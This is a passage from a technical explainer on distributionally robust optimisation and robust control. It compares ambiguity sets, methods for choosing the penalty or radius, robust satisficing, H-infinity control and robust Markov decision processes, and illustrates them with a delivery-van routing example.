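Relative entropy around the record was almost useless, because reweighting the recorded demands cannot produce demand above the recorded maximum. With 16 periods, relative entropy around a fitted log-normal (a model in which the logarithm of demand is normally distributed) beat Wasserstein under three of the four shifts. Its largest advantage was against shocks that hit every product together. A Wasserstein adversary can produce such shocks only by moving all five demands at once, and each move counts toward its distance limit. With 128 periods, Wasserstein did better under the three shifts other than these shared shocks.

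Robust decisions based on the wrong family of models can do worse than decisions with no protection. A normal distribution fitted to the same data had too thin a tail, and with 128 periods of data, the robust order based on it did worse than the order with no robustness under all four shifts. More data did not help because the error was in the shape of the model, not its estimated parameters.

The log-normal did well partly because the true distribution was a mixture of two log-normals, which made the log-normal family a well-informed guess. The sampling method also helped. Brenner and Amin solved each problem on 100 scenarios, drawn mainly from the costly region and weighted to correct for this. When they instead selected scenarios from plain draws of the same log-normal, with the same number of cost evaluations, the first figure in the log-normal row rose from 52 to 238. Using a finite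 set of scenarios also hides the heavy-tail problem. Log-normal demand has an infinite exponential average when each lost sale has a fixed cost, so the exact worst case would be infinite at any radius above zero. The protection they measured therefore depends on how many scenarios they drew and where.

In their larger experiment, they planned wind, solar, gas, battery and transmission capacity for 20 zones of the Texas grid. They built plans from half a year, one year or five years of data from 2001 to 2010, and tested them on 2020, the most extreme year for high demand between 2001 and 2020. The reference was a normalising flow, a neural network that turns random noise into artificial days resembling the recorded ones. With half a year of data, plans built around the flow cost 12.7 to 22.2 billion dollars a year less in the 2020 test than plans built around the recorded days, depending on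 the settings. With five years of data, they cost 3.8 to 13.8 billion dollars a year less.

The gain over a method that both moved and reweighted recorded days was smaller and shrank faster, from $2.3–6.5 billion with half a year of data to $0.07–0.76 billion with five years. At its widest setting, that method raised demand zone by zone to as much as 2.4 times the highest recorded total. Demand on the worst days of 2020 was within the recorded range. Those days were severe because that demand coincided with low wind and solar output across the zones, a pattern the flow reproduced. Brenner and Amin chose some of their settings after comparing results on the 2020 days, so the gains may be overstated.

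A fitted reference also lacks the statistical guarantees available for sets centred on the record. The ambiguity set contains the true distribution only if the radius is at least as large as the model's error, which cannot be determined from the record. Brenner and Amin chose the radius by experiment. If the fitted model still rules out what happens next, no radius is large enough.

### Keeping the adversary realistic

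Researchers have also tried to make the adversary more realistic by changing the measure. A Wasserstein worst case usually consists of separate points, even when the real quantity varies continuously. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Contextual Distributionally Robust Optimization with Causal and Continuous Structure*, add a relative-entropy term to the cost of transport, which spreads each moved point into a cloud. They also require the adversary's changes to follow the order of events, so when it moves a recorded forecast, the new forecast may depend on the old one but not on what later happened on the pass. The entropy term brings back a tail condition, because the worst case is infinite if the average of the exponentiated loss over these clouds is infinite for every θ.

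*Distributionally Robust Optimization via Diffusion Ambiguity Modeling* (Wen and Yang, 2025) uses a diffusion model, which generates data by starting from random noise and removing it in small steps. An adversary adjusts the diffusion model's parameters to generate data that raise a predictor's error, while keeping the diffusion model's training error on the real data below a limit. The algorithm then trains the predictor on the generated data and repeats the process.

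The limit on training error also bounds relative entropy, but with the two distributions in reverse order, so the log ratio is averaged under the real data instead of the adversary's alternative. This reversed relative entropy is infinite if the adversary removes something the data contain, but stays finite if the adversary only adds something new.

Wen and Yang tested the method on predicting renewable energy in regions and years that differed from the training data. Its average squared error was 0.0163, compared with 0.0288 for relative entropy, 0.0342 for Wasserstein and 0.0450 for ordinary training. Its largest error on any test set was 0.0509, compared with 0.0831 to 0.0946 for the other three methods.

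These results come from one task and from the method's developers, and they do not show that the adversary was realistic. Reversed relative entropy does not prevent absurd outcomes. Putting 5 per cent of the probability on 12 cm of snow, and scaling down everything else in proportion, gives a value of about 0.05 whether the temperature is 6°C or −4°C. Any realism has to come from the diffusion model, which can provide it if generating impossible weather raises the model's training error.

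### Doubting which model is right, or whether any is

Sometimes the builder has several models, each with few parameters and its own justification. The company might have one estimate of road closures based on the regional climate and another based on recent winters. Hansen and Sargent (2022), in *Structured ambiguity and model misspecification*, call such models *structured*. They call the other distributions that are statistically close to a structured model *unstructured*. These represent ways the structured models could be wrong, though nobody proposes them as theories.

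Hansen and Sargent's earlier work used a single reference model and treated every competing theory as just another nearby distribution. To separate doubt about which theory is right from doubt about all of them, they now replace the single reference with a family, Q. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues provide axioms for the resulting rule, which charges the adversary only for its deviation from the nearest member of the family. With relative entropy, and returning to utilities, the score of an action is

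V = min over p of { E_p[u] + θ min over q in Q of KL(p‖q) } = min over q in Q of { −θ log E_q[exp(−u/θ)] }

The builder computes the ordinary multiplier score around each structured model and keeps the lowest. This reduces to the multiplier rule when Q has one member, and to the worst case over Q when θ is infinite. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues interpret the second case as the choice of someone who is unsure which model is right but does not fear that all of them are wrong.

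Doubt about which model is right and fear that both are wrong can lead to different routes. In the previous section's example, the cautious plan (the valley) is better on average than the fast plan (the pass) when the probability of disruption is above 1/7. Suppose that probability is 0.05 under the climate model and 0.12 under the recent-winters model. The pass is then better on average under both models, so someone who only doubts which is right will take it. Its worst average across the two models is 6.40, compared with 5.76 for the valley. Someone who fears that both models are wrong and sets θ at 20 gets 3.02 for the pass and 5.75 for the valley, and so takes the valley.

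Listing the second model matters too. With 0.05 as the only reference and θ still at 20, the pass scores 6.79 and the valley 5.90, so the vans take the pass. The adversary incurs a penalty of about 0.75 for raising the probability to 0.12. If 0.12 is also a structured model, the adversary can start there without a penalty. A family of models can also widen the adversary's options. Relative entropy from the nearest member is infinite only when no member allows the alternative, so the adversary can use landslides if one structured model includes them.

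Taking the lowest score arguably gives too much influence to the most pessimistic theory. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues trace this rule to an axiom they call caution, which requires a person to choose a sure result over an uncertain action unless the action scores at least as well around every structured model. Without this axiom, a person can combine the scores less extremely, for example by averaging them, and still allow for error in each model.

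A builder may also trust some features of a model and doubt the rest. *Misspecification-Averse Estimation* (Andrews, Li and Shang, 2026) introduces *constrained multiplier preferences* for this case. The adversary may use only distributions that satisfy certain constraints, which typically fix averages that the builder trusts. Within those constraints, it incurs a relative-entropy penalty for deviating from the model.

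For example, the company might trust the five-morning record's figure that it snows on 60 per cent of winter mornings, but doubt its split between light and heavy snow. With the 60 per cent fixed and θ = 40, the adversary can raise the probability of the snowiest morning to only 0.33 instead of 0.41, and the pass scores 18.3 minutes instead of 20.9. The constraint removes protection against snow becoming more frequent, so the company should impose it only if it has good evidence for the 60 per cent.

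Andrews and colleagues apply the rule to estimating unknown quantities from large samples. If the researcher has general doubts about the model but imposes no constraints, and measures loss by squared error, the best estimator is still ordinary maximum likelihood, as it would be if they trusted the model completely. Constraints can change the best estimator when they fix more than the means of the chosen statistics, for example by also fixing their variances.

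### From the feared failure to the rule

The table gives a starting point for each kind of failure. In every case, the builder still has to decide how far the adversary may deviate from the reference model.

| Feared failure | Reference model | Measure of deviation | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded conditions become more or less common | The record, if it is long | Relative entropy or chi-squared | Cannot produce anything outside the record |
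| Rare losses with no upper limit | The record or a fitted model | Chi-squared | Needs a finite variance |
| Extremes or combinations missing from a short record | A fitted model with a suitable tail | Relative entropy if losses have a limit, otherwise chi-squared | The wrong family can be worse than no protection |
| Small errors or tampering in individual inputs | The record | Wasserstein distance, with infinite cost for impossible changes | May still allow implausible combinations |
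| Altered inputs and changed frequencies together | The record | Transport combined with relative entropy or chi-squared | Can be very pessimistic |
| One of several theories is right, but nobody knows which | A family of structured models | None: the worst case over the family | No protection if all are wrong |
| Every available theory is an approximation | A family of structured models | Relative entropy from the nearest member | The most pessimistic theory can dominate |
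| A model is reliable in some respects only | A structured model or family | Relative entropy, with the trusted features fixed | No protection if a trusted feature changes |

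## Choosing the penalty parameter

The multiplier rule sends the vans over the pass when θ is 50 and through the valley when θ is 20, and nothing in the formula favours either value. Because θ is hard to interpret on its own, the practical methods start from something easier to judge, such as how quickly data would expose a wrong model, how far conditions might shift, or how much average performance the builder can spare. They can disagree, because they assume different things about the future. (In control problems θ also has a lower limit, below which no policy has a finite score.)

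### Models that the record could not rule out

Anderson, Hansen and Sargent (2003), in *A Quartet of Semigroups for Model Specification, Robustness, Prices of Risk, and Model Detection*, proposed considering only those worst-case models that the data could not easily tell from the reference model. Their measure is the *detection error*, the probability that a statistical test picks the wrong one of the two models. To use it, the builder takes these steps:

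1. Pick a trial θ and compute the worst-case model for the action under consideration.
2. Suppose that the reference model is true, and work out how often a record as long as the real one would mislead a likelihood-ratio test. This test picks whichever model gives the record the higher probability.
3. Do the same on the supposition that the worst-case model is true.
4. Average the two error rates.
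5. Lower θ until the average falls to a chosen floor, such as 10 or 20 per cent.

At θ = 20, the adversary raises the probability of disruption on the fast plan from 0.10 to 0.33. With ten mornings of data, the test selects the worst-case model if there are two or more disruptions. Two or more occur 26 per cent of the time under the reference model, and fewer than two occur 11 per cent of the time under the worst-case model, so the average error is about 18 per cent. With 50 mornings, the threshold is ten disruptions and the average error drops to about 2 per cent.

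| θ | Disruption in the worst-case model for fast | Error after 10 mornings | Error after 50 mornings | Error after 100 mornings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.17 | 37% | 24% | 16% |
| 41 | 0.19 | 34% | 19% | 10% |
| 20 | 0.33 | 18% | 2% | 0.2% |

A company with 100 mornings on record and a floor of 20 per cent would need a θ above 50 and would take the pass. With a floor of 10 per cent, θ would be just below 41, and the valley would be slightly better. The choice of route in this case depends on the floor, which is a convention.

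The answer also depends on which action the builder tests. The valley's worst-case model stays above the 10 per cent floor until θ falls to about 2.7. A builder who tested only that model might choose θ = 3, at which the adversary makes disruption on the pass almost certain. Testing the worst-case model for every serious candidate action is safer. The builder could also convert the floor into a single radius, here about 0.035, and use it for every plan.

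The calculation assumes that the mornings are independent and that a single model produced the whole record, so it measures only uncertainty about the past. With 1,000 mornings, a 10 per cent floor lets the adversary raise disruption only to about 0.13, below the break-even point of 1/7, so the vans take the pass. A longer record justifies more trust in the figure for past winters, but it does not show whether the road authority will start closing the pass at lighter snowfall next year, and the detection error does not limit such a change.

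### A radius that shrinks as the record grows

A builder can also choose the radius so that the ambiguity set around the record contains the distribution that generated it with, say, 95 per cent probability. For relative entropy and outcomes that fall into a few categories, the usual large-sample formula is

η = c / (2n)

Here n is the number of observations and c is the 95 per cent point of a chi-squared distribution with degrees of freedom equal to the number of categories minus one. With two categories, disrupted and normal mornings, c is 3.84. With 100 mornings, the radius is 0.019 and the set includes disruption probabilities up to 0.16, so the vans take the valley. If the observed rate stays at 10 per cent, the radius becomes small enough for the vans to take the pass after about 210 mornings.

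That formula is only approximate. *Globalized Adversarial Regret Optimization* (Kurtz and van Parys, 2026) describes the stricter approach, which takes an inequality that bounds the probability of a large estimation error and solves it for the size of the error. For a frequency, the standard choice is Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds the error by √(log(2/δ)/(2n)) with probability at least 1 − δ. At 95 per cent confidence and 100 mornings, the bound is 0.14, so the company must guard against disruption probabilities up to 0.24. It would need about 1,000 mornings before it could take the pass.

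With many variables, the amount of data required can become impractically large. *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts* (Li, Mao et al., 2026) reviews the guarantees for Wasserstein sets. In the general guarantee, the radius shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/d), where n is the sample size and d is the number of variables, provided d is greater than two. With ten variables, halving the radius takes 1,024 times as much data. For more structured problems, such as linear models, a radius proportional to 1/√n is enough, so halving it takes four times as much data.

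A bound of this kind also depends on facts about the data that the builder may not know. Kurtz and van Parys note that if someone has corrupted a share ε of the records, even the best estimators have an error margin that includes a term proportional to √ε, which more data cannot remove. For neural networks and similar predictors, the provable bound on the error can be so much larger than the typical error that a set based on it is useless.

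Even when the statistics work perfectly, a shrinking radius protects only against sampling error. As the sample size n grows, the radius goes to zero and the robust rule becomes the ordinary one. Li and colleagues observe that this makes distributionally robust optimisation a remedy for overfitting (learning accidents of a particular sample) rather than for sizeable shifts.

### Trying out values on held-out data

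Validation is the standard way to set a tuning parameter in machine learning. The builder holds out some data, uses the rest to compute a decision for each of several values of θ or η, and keeps the value whose decision does best on the held-out data. This method doesn't require a formula for the radius, but the held-out data must resemble the conditions the system will meet.

The choice can matter a good deal. In *Distributionally Robust Regret Optimal Control Under Moment-Based Ambiguity Sets*, Al Taha and Bitar (2025) simulated a simple moving system that a controller steers for ten steps against random disturbances. They built each controller from 23 sample runs and repeated the experiment 200 times. At a radius of zero, all the robust controllers were identical to the ordinary one. As the radius grew, their average cost under the true distribution first fell, then rose again for several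 of them. At large radii, a controller built to minimise worst-case cost over a Wasserstein set did worse than the ordinary controller.

One controller avoided the later deterioration, partly because of how the test was set up. As its radius grows, it approaches a classical design, which was the best possible one in this test because the disturbances were independent from step to step. Nobody can calculate the best radius in practice because it depends on the true distribution, so Al Taha and Bitar suggest estimating it from held-out data. Their training and test runs came from the same distribution, so the gains they measured came from correcting a poor estimate, not from handling a distribution shift.

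Validation on any data from the old conditions has the same limitation. Held-out mornings from the same winters will have a disruption rate near 10 per cent. On those mornings the pass averages 7 and the valley averages 5.8, so validation will favour a θ above 41 no matter how likely the weather or the road authority is to change.

The builder has to hold out whole environments to see any benefit under shift. Suppose that three winters of equal length had disruption rates of 4, 6 and 20 per cent. The company sets one winter aside, chooses a route using data from the other two, scores it on the missing winter, and repeats this for each winter. With an infinite θ, it takes the pass every time, scoring 8.8, 8.2 and 4.0. With θ at 15, it takes the valley every time, scoring 5.92, 5.88 and 5.60.

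The pass still has the higher average score, 7 against 5.8, because the three winters together make up the original record. A company would choose the valley only if it selected θ by its score in the worst held-out winter. Holding out environments therefore helps only if the selection gives extra weight to the bad ones, and even then it can prepare the system only for the kinds of differences already on record.

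*Calibration of Distributionally Robust Empirical Optimization Models* (Gotoh, Kim and Lim, 2021) gives a reason to use a modest amount of robustness even without evidence of a shift. It shows that, when the objective and the penalty on deviation are smooth, a little robustness reduces the variance of the reward to first order but lowers the average reward only to second order. This is because the average is flat at the ordinary optimum, so a small step away barely lowers it, whereas the variance usually has a slope there.

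For instance, suppose the company can split its vans, and that congestion makes the average value 5.8 + 2.4x − 2x² when a share x takes the pass, with a variance of 81x². The ordinary choice is x = 0.6, worth 6.52. Using the approximate score from earlier, the average minus the variance divided by 2θ, the results are:

| θ | Share over the pass | Average value lost | Reduction in variance |
|---|---|---|---|
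| infinite | 0.600 | 0 | 0 |
| 400 | 0.571 | 0.0017 | 9% |
| 200 | 0.545 | 0.0061 | 18% |

Halving θ from 400 to 200 nearly doubles the reduction in variance. It also more than triples the loss of average value, but that loss is still under 0.1%. The argument fails when decisions change abruptly instead of gradually. If the vans must all take one route, the company loses no average value until θ falls to 41, and then loses 1.2 at once.

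Gotoh, Kim and Lim recommend resampling the data to estimate the mean and variance of the reward at each level of robustness, then choosing a level from the resulting curve. In their examples, a fixed 90 per cent confidence level could be very conservative, while choosing the level of robustness with the highest estimated mean reward often gave too little robustness.

### Starting from a tolerated loss

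A manager who cannot name a radius may still be able to say how much average performance the company can afford to lose. *Robust satisficing*, which Long, Sim and Zhou introduced in 2023, begins with that figure:

1. Find the best average utility that any action achieves under the reference model.
2. Subtract a tolerance to get a target, τ.
3. For each action that beats the target under the reference model, find its *fragility*. This is the smallest κ for which the action's average utility under any other model is at least τ minus κ times that model's deviation.
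4. Take the action with the lowest fragility.

There is no ambiguity set, and the target has to hold only if the reference model is right.

*Robust Satisficing Ensemble* (Cetinkaya, Agirman and Tekin, 2026) uses this method with relative entropy to combine several trained classifiers and guard against changes in how common each class is. It shows that an action's fragility is then the value of θ at which its multiplier score equals the target. The builder chooses a tolerance, which determines the penalty parameter.

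The vans average 7 on the pass, which is the best available, and 5.8 in the valley. With a tolerance of 1.5, the target is 5.5 and both routes meet it. The vans take the valley because its fragility is about 1, compared with about 34 for the pass. With a tolerance of 1, the target is 6, which the valley misses, so the vans take the pass, with a fragility of 48. The route changes at a tolerance of 1.2, the difference between the two averages when the records are right. A manager can argue about that number more easily than about whether θ should be above or below 41.

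Cetinkaya and colleagues also derive an approximation for small tolerances. To first order, fragility is half the variance of the loss divided by the slack, which is the gap between the action's average and the target. For the pass with a target of 6, this gives (81/2)/1 = 40.5. The next term, which depends on skewness, adds 8 and brings the estimate to 48.5, close to the exact figure.

Setting a target can give a tighter guarantee than picking θ in advance. If disruption rises to 0.33, the target of 5.5 and the valley's fragility of 1 guarantee an average of 5.3, and the true average is 5.34. The multiplier rule at θ = 20 guaranteed only 1.79 for the same route and shift.

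Satisficing may lead to decisions that other rules can also reach. Kurtz and van Parys prove that, under convexity conditions, some satisficing solution is also the robust solution for some radius. In their example of choosing where to put a service hub, accepting a cost 4 per cent above the minimum leads to the same location as a Wasserstein radius of 0.1. Satisficing returns no decision if the worst-case cost grows faster than linearly with the deviation, because no finite κ then satisfies the guarantee.

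### When the size or the direction of a shift is known

Since the two methods often share the same menu of decisions, the practical difference lies in how well each uses what the builder knows. Li and colleagues compare them by bounding the *excess loss* after a shift, meaning the loss of the trained decision minus the lowest loss achievable under the new distribution. Let W be the Wasserstein distance between the old and new distributions, and L the most that the loss can change per unit of movement in a data point. The bounds are

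ordinary training: L × W + G

DRO with radius r: L × (distance from the new distribution to the ambiguity set) + A(r) + G

satisficing: κ × W + ε + G

G is the part shared by the three bounds, which is the difference between the best achievable losses before and after the shift, plus a sampling error that shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. A(r) is the most that an adversary with radius r could add to the loss of the decision that was best before the shift. ε is the tolerance, and κ is at most L. In DRO, a larger radius brings the new distribution closer to the set, or inside it, but also increases A(r). Satisficing reduces the loss per unit of distance without changing the distance, but adds ε to the bound.

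Suppose first that the builder knows how far the distribution will move but not in which direction. Li and colleagues set the DRO radius to that distance, and the satisficing target to the worst loss that the ordinary decision could suffer within that distance. The two penalties, A(r) and ε, then agree up to sampling error. The comparison favours DRO because the new distribution lies inside the DRO set, so the first term of that bound vanishes, while satisficing still has κ × W.

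In the opposite case, the builder knows the direction (demand will rise, for example) and has to guess the amount. DRO gets a radius that just reaches the guessed distribution, and satisficing gets a target equal to the ordinary decision's loss under it. DRO now has the larger penalty, because its adversary may move in every direction, including those the builder has ruled out. Satisficing has the better bound, again up to sampling error, if

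guessed distance / true distance ≤ 1 − κ/L

If κ is 60 per cent of L, the guess must be at most 40 per cent of the true shift. When the guess is right or too high, DRO's first term is zero but its penalty is still larger, so the bounds do not determine which rule does better. DRO may also do better when the shift is in the worst possible direction.

A smaller theoretical bound does not guarantee a smaller loss. Li and colleagues give a small example in which the loss is |1 − xz|, the decision x lies between 0 and 1, and z always equals 1 in the training data. Ordinary training and DRO with any radius below 1 both choose x = 1, while satisficing with a tolerance of 0.6 chooses x = 0.4.

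| New value of z | Loss, ordinary training and DRO | Loss, satisficing |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 2 | 0.2 |

Satisficing does far better after the large upward shift and worse in the other two cases. DRO gains nothing here, and its bound is never lower than the bound for ordinary training, because increasing the radius raises A(r) by as much as it can lower the distance term. DRO's bound is lower only where A(r) grows more slowly than L × r.

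Li and colleagues also tested both methods on a stock-ordering problem in which a network of sites orders before demand is known and can make up shortages later through transfers and emergency orders. They assumed demand would rise by an uncertain amount. When early orders were cheap, satisficing had the lower total cost if the planner had greatly underestimated the rise. This advantage shrank as early orders became more expensive, and it reversed when the planner had overestimated the rise. The methods therefore need testing with the costs of the actual problem. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their settings may not be the best in practice and that a planner may not have the information they assume.

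### Whether the promised value holds

A robust rule produces a decision together with a promise: the worst-case value, which the true average should not fall below. The builder can choose the radius so that the promise holds with a stated probability. Ohnemus, Fochesato and colleagues (2025), in *Loss-aware distributionally robust optimization via trainable optimal transport ambiguity sets*, write this as a requirement that the true expected loss stay at or below the promised one with probability at least 1 − β. It is sufficient for the ambiguity set to contain the true distribution with that probability, which the builder can estimate by resampling:

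1. Treat the record as if it were the true distribution.
2. Draw many new records of the same length from it, with replacement.
3. Measure the distance from each new record to the original.
4. Count the share of new records whose distance is within the radius.

A builder can raise the radius until the share reaches 1 − β. Ohnemus and colleagues instead adjust the distance measure so that the set excludes distributions that would only inflate the worst case.

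When the reference model is a forecast, Zhou, Cucuzzella and Zhu (2026), in *Calibrating Ambiguity Set via Diagnostic Transport for Distributionally Robust Optimization*, instead correct the forecast using held-out data. They record where each outcome fell in the forecast distribution. Suppose that only 80 per cent of mornings had less snow than the forecast's 90 per cent point. The method moves the 80 per cent point out to that amount of snow, corrects the other points in the same way, and measures distances on the corrected scale. The radius then has to cover only the error left in the correction and the error from using a finite number of scenarios, both of which shrink with more data and computation.

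This method requires outcomes within a known range and forecast probabilities that vary smoothly. It also requires held-out observations that are independent of each other and of the data used to fit the forecast, and that come from the conditions in which the system will work. Resampling also depends on the observations matching those conditions, because it only redraws from the existing data.

Good results are poor evidence that an ambiguity set contains the true distribution, because the decision can be right, and even the promised minimum can hold, when the set misses it. With the radius of 0.019 from 100 mornings, the company takes the valley and expects an average of at least 5.67. The set contains neither a disruption rate of 0.03 nor one of 0.33. If the true rate is 0.03, the valley averages 5.94, which is above the promised minimum. If it is 0.33, the valley averages 5.34, which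 is below the minimum but still much better than the pass, which would average about zero.

A robust decision rule can perform well even when it misses its coverage target. Guo (2026), in *Learning Predictive Ambiguity Sets for Decision-Focused Distributionally Robust Optimization*, trained a neural network to choose a new radius each day for a portfolio of 20 large American companies. The radius was meant to exceed the forecast error on 90 per cent of days, but it did so on about 76 per cent of the 515 test days. Guo attributes the shortfall to other parts of the training objective that reward smaller radii and better returns. The portfolio still earned 26.3 per cent a year, against 6.9 per cent for equal holdings of every share.

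A single fixed radius, chosen by validation, earned 27.5 per cent, slightly more than the learned radius, but its worst month was slightly worse. When Guo removed the part of the objective that targeted 90 per cent coverage, the learned radius collapsed, coverage fell to zero and the portfolio lost 10.6 per cent a year. The portfolio evidently needed some coverage, but it did not have to hit the stated level. This is one test on one set of shares, and covering each day's forecast error is a different task from covering the true distribution.

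### Planning for a range of radii

Each of these procedures produces a single θ or η, and a decision tuned to one radius may do very badly just outside it. Kurtz and van Parys propose choosing a range of radii instead. For every radius in the range, they compute the best achievable worst-case cost, which is what a planner who knew the right radius could guarantee. They then choose the decision whose worst-case cost stays closest to that benchmark across the range, measuring the gap either in absolute terms or as a share of the benchmark. This gives a guarantee at every radius in the range, which is useful where a regulator wants to see performance at several levels of probability, as the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission does. In some problems, though, even the smallest achievable gap is large.

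Suppose the vans' range starts at a radius of zero and extends until the probability of disruption reaches a maximum of p. The valley's largest gap is at zero, where it is 1.2 worse than the pass. The pass's largest gap is at the other end of the range, where it is 28p − 4 worse than the valley. The valley therefore has the smaller maximum gap if p is above 0.186. The company doesn't have to decide whether the probability of disruption could reach 0.25 or 0.6 in a bad year, because it would choose the valley in either case.

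## Decisions over time: robust control and reinforcement learning

A controller acts repeatedly on a system whose state depends on its earlier actions, so a small error in its model can feed back on itself and grow. By the 1970s, engineers had a standard way to compute the best controller for a linear system with quadratic costs and normally distributed shocks. If this controller can measure the whole state exactly, the system stays stable even when the control has up to twice the effect that the model assumes. In practice, sensors are noisy and miss parts of the state, so the controller has to act on an estimate that a Kalman filter computes from the measurements. Doyle (1978), in *Guaranteed margins for LQG regulators*, showed that a controller using such an estimate has no guaranteed margin for error in the model.

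Doyle's proof is an example with two state variables. Suppose the control's real effect is m times what the filter assumes, so that m = 1 when the model is right. The system can be stable only if

1 − (d + f − 4)/(2df) < m < 1 + 1/(df)

Here f = 2 + √(4 + q) is the controller's gain, or how strongly it reacts, and q is the weight on state deviations relative to control effort. The filter's gain is d = 2 + √(4 + σ), where σ is the strength of the shocks. When q and σ are both 1, the system is stable only if m is between 0.88 and 1.06. When both are 10,000, a control just 0.01 per cent stronger than the model assumes makes the system unstable. Engineers often raised q and σ because they believed this made a controller less sensitive to error. Doyle concluded that designers must test the margins of each design separately.

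### A game against one disturbance

Robust control makes the model's error part of the optimisation. Take a system that starts at a distance x from its target. The controller chooses u = −kx, a disturbance w then shifts the result, and the cost is

(x + u + w)² + u²

The first term is the squared remaining distance and the second is the squared effort. An adversary chooses the disturbance w to maximise their sum minus θw², so θ here is the penalty per unit of squared disturbance.

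Write a for x + u. If θ is above 1, the adversary's best choice is w = a/(θ − 1), which brings its total, apart from the effort term, to a²θ/(θ − 1). The controller therefore minimises (x + u)²θ/(θ − 1) + u², and the solution is

k = θ/(2θ − 1)

The table shows the results for x = 1.

| θ | k | Adversary's w | Cost if w = 0 | Cost if w = 0.5 | Cost if w = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| infinite | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 | 1.25 | 2.50 |
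| 2 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.56 | 1.14 | 2.22 |
| 1.25 | 0.83 | 0.67 | 0.72 | 1.14 | 2.06 |

With θ at 2, the robust controller's cost is 11 per cent higher than the ordinary controller's when nothing disturbs the system, and 11 per cent lower when w = 1. With θ at 1.25, it is 44 per cent higher in the first case and 18 per cent lower in the second. The robust controllers do even worse against the ordinary one when the disturbance helps. If w = −0.5, the cost is 0.25 for the ordinary controller, 0.47 with θ at 2 and 0.81 with θ at 1.25.

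The robust action is also the best reply to the worst-case disturbance. At θ = 2, the robust controller chooses u = −2/3, the same action it would choose if it knew that w would be 1/3. Hansen and colleagues prove more generally that if the order in which the two players move makes no difference, the robust decision is optimal under some fixed model.

### Why θ has a lower limit

If θ is below 1, every increase in a large disturbance adds more to the cost than to the penalty. The adversary then increases the disturbance without limit, so no action has a finite score. This problem did not arise in the delivery van example because the utilities there were bounded.

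The lower limit on θ rises the longer the system runs, since a disturbance today also raises the costs of later periods. Suppose the next state is always x + u + w and the same cost applies in every period. Working backwards from the last period gives a limit of 1.71 for two periods, and the limit approaches 2 as the number of periods grows. In the long run, the best k is 0.62 with no robustness, 0.72 at θ = 5 and 0.88 at θ = 2.5. As θ falls to 2, the best k approaches 1, the value at which the controller cancels the entire deviation in each period.

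The number 2 measures how much disturbances can hurt the best-protected controller. With the ordinary controller, a steady disturbance of size w makes the state settle at 1.62w and the cost at 3.6w² a period. With k = 1, the state settles at w and the cost at 2w² a period. If this second controller starts from the target, its total cost can never exceed twice the sum of the squared disturbances, whether or not they are steady. No other controller has a lower worst-case ratio of total cost to summed squared disturbances. *H-infinity control* is the branch of engineering that looks for the controller with the smallest worst-case ratio. That ratio is the lower limit on θ, although engineers usually quote its square root.

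An H-infinity controller gives up some average performance. When the disturbances are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, the ordinary controller has an average cost of 1.62 per period, and the controller with k = 1 has an average cost of 2.

Doubling the variance of those shocks doubles both costs, so the ordinary controller still has the lower cost. *Benign Geometry and Distributional Robustness of H2 Synthesis* (Sharifi Kolarijani, Mohajerin Esfahani and colleagues, 2026) proves that the ordinary controller remains optimal for linear systems with any number of variables, provided that the controller observes the full state and the adversary may choose only the distribution of independent, identically distributed shocks with zero mean. The result holds for sets of distributions based on relative entropy and on Wasserstein distance. The choice of set affects how much performance the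 designer can guarantee, but not which controller is optimal.

A robust controller is therefore worth using only against disturbances that persist or depend on the state, as those caused by errors in the model's dynamics do. The relative-entropy adversary of Hansen and colleagues can produce such disturbances. In continuous time, it can give the shocks a drift, including one that depends on the state, but it cannot change their volatility without incurring an infinite penalty.

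### The same controller from dislike of risk

David Jacobson in 1973 and Peter Whittle in 1981 studied a controller that treats its model as correct but gives extra weight to large costs. It minimises the average of exp(cost/τ), where a smaller τ increases that weight. Hansen and colleagues credit them with showing that this *risk-sensitive* problem has the same solution as a robust game with a penalty.

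The multiplier rule's equivalence to risk aversion, seen earlier with the vans, carries over to the one-step example. Let w be normally distributed with mean zero and variance v. Shifting its mean by w has a relative entropy of w²/(2v), so a penalty of θw² amounts to 2θv per unit of relative entropy. With τ set to 2θv, the risk-sensitive score works out as

τ log E[exp((a + w)²/τ)] = a²θ/(θ − 1) + a constant

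The constant does not depend on u, so the controller chooses the same k as before. The average on the left is infinite when θ is 1 or less, so the lower limit on θ is another case of the heavy-tail problem.

### Working backwards with an adversary

Planners usually solve problems with many periods by starting from the end. The value of each state is the highest total, over the available actions, of today's reward and the average value of tomorrow's state. This relation is the *Bellman equation*. With a relative-entropy penalty in each period, it becomes

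V(s) = max over actions of { −θ log E_q[exp(−(r + γV(s′))/θ)] }

Here r is the reward, s′ is the next state and γ is a discount factor, which gives later rewards less weight. The adversary now distorts the next state as well as the current reward.

Suppose the vans run for two days with θ at 50, where the one-day rule sends them over the pass. A first-day disruption on the pass now leaves a backlog that lowers the second day's utility by 10, but a disruption in the valley does not. With no discounting, expected utility over the two days is 13.0 if the vans take the pass on the first day and 12.8 if they take the valley, so the ordinary rule still picks the pass. The robust scores are 10.27 for the pass and 11.85 for the valley, so the robust rule switches to the valley. The backlog lowers the pass's expected utility by 1.0 but its robust score by 1.83, because the adversary raises the probability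 of disruption to 0.20 when a disruption does more harm, compared with 0.17 before.

The builder can instead give the adversary a set of allowed transition probabilities. A problem with states, actions, rewards and transition probabilities is a *Markov decision process*, and it becomes a *robust Markov decision process* when the probabilities may be anything within a set. If B(s, a) is the set for action a in state s, the value of that action is

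Q(s, a) = min over P in B(s, a) of E_P[r + γ max over a′ of Q(s′, a′)]

*Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Schott, Gherbi and colleagues, 2026) describes robust value iteration, the standard algorithm, and briefly proves that it works. The algorithm starts with a table of zeros and repeatedly applies the equation to every entry. For any fixed transition probabilities, each round shrinks the largest gap between two tables to at most γ times its previous size. Taking the minimum over a set of probabilities preserves this bound, so the algorithm converges to the same answer from any starting table. With γ at 0.9, 50 rounds reduce the error to at most about 0.5% of its initial size.

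### An adversary that chooses separately in each state

Robust value iteration requires that the adversary choose from B(s, a) independently of its choices for other state-action pairs. Researchers call a set with this property *rectangular*. Without it, the worst model at one step may depend on what the adversary chose at earlier steps, and the planner cannot solve the problem one state at a time.

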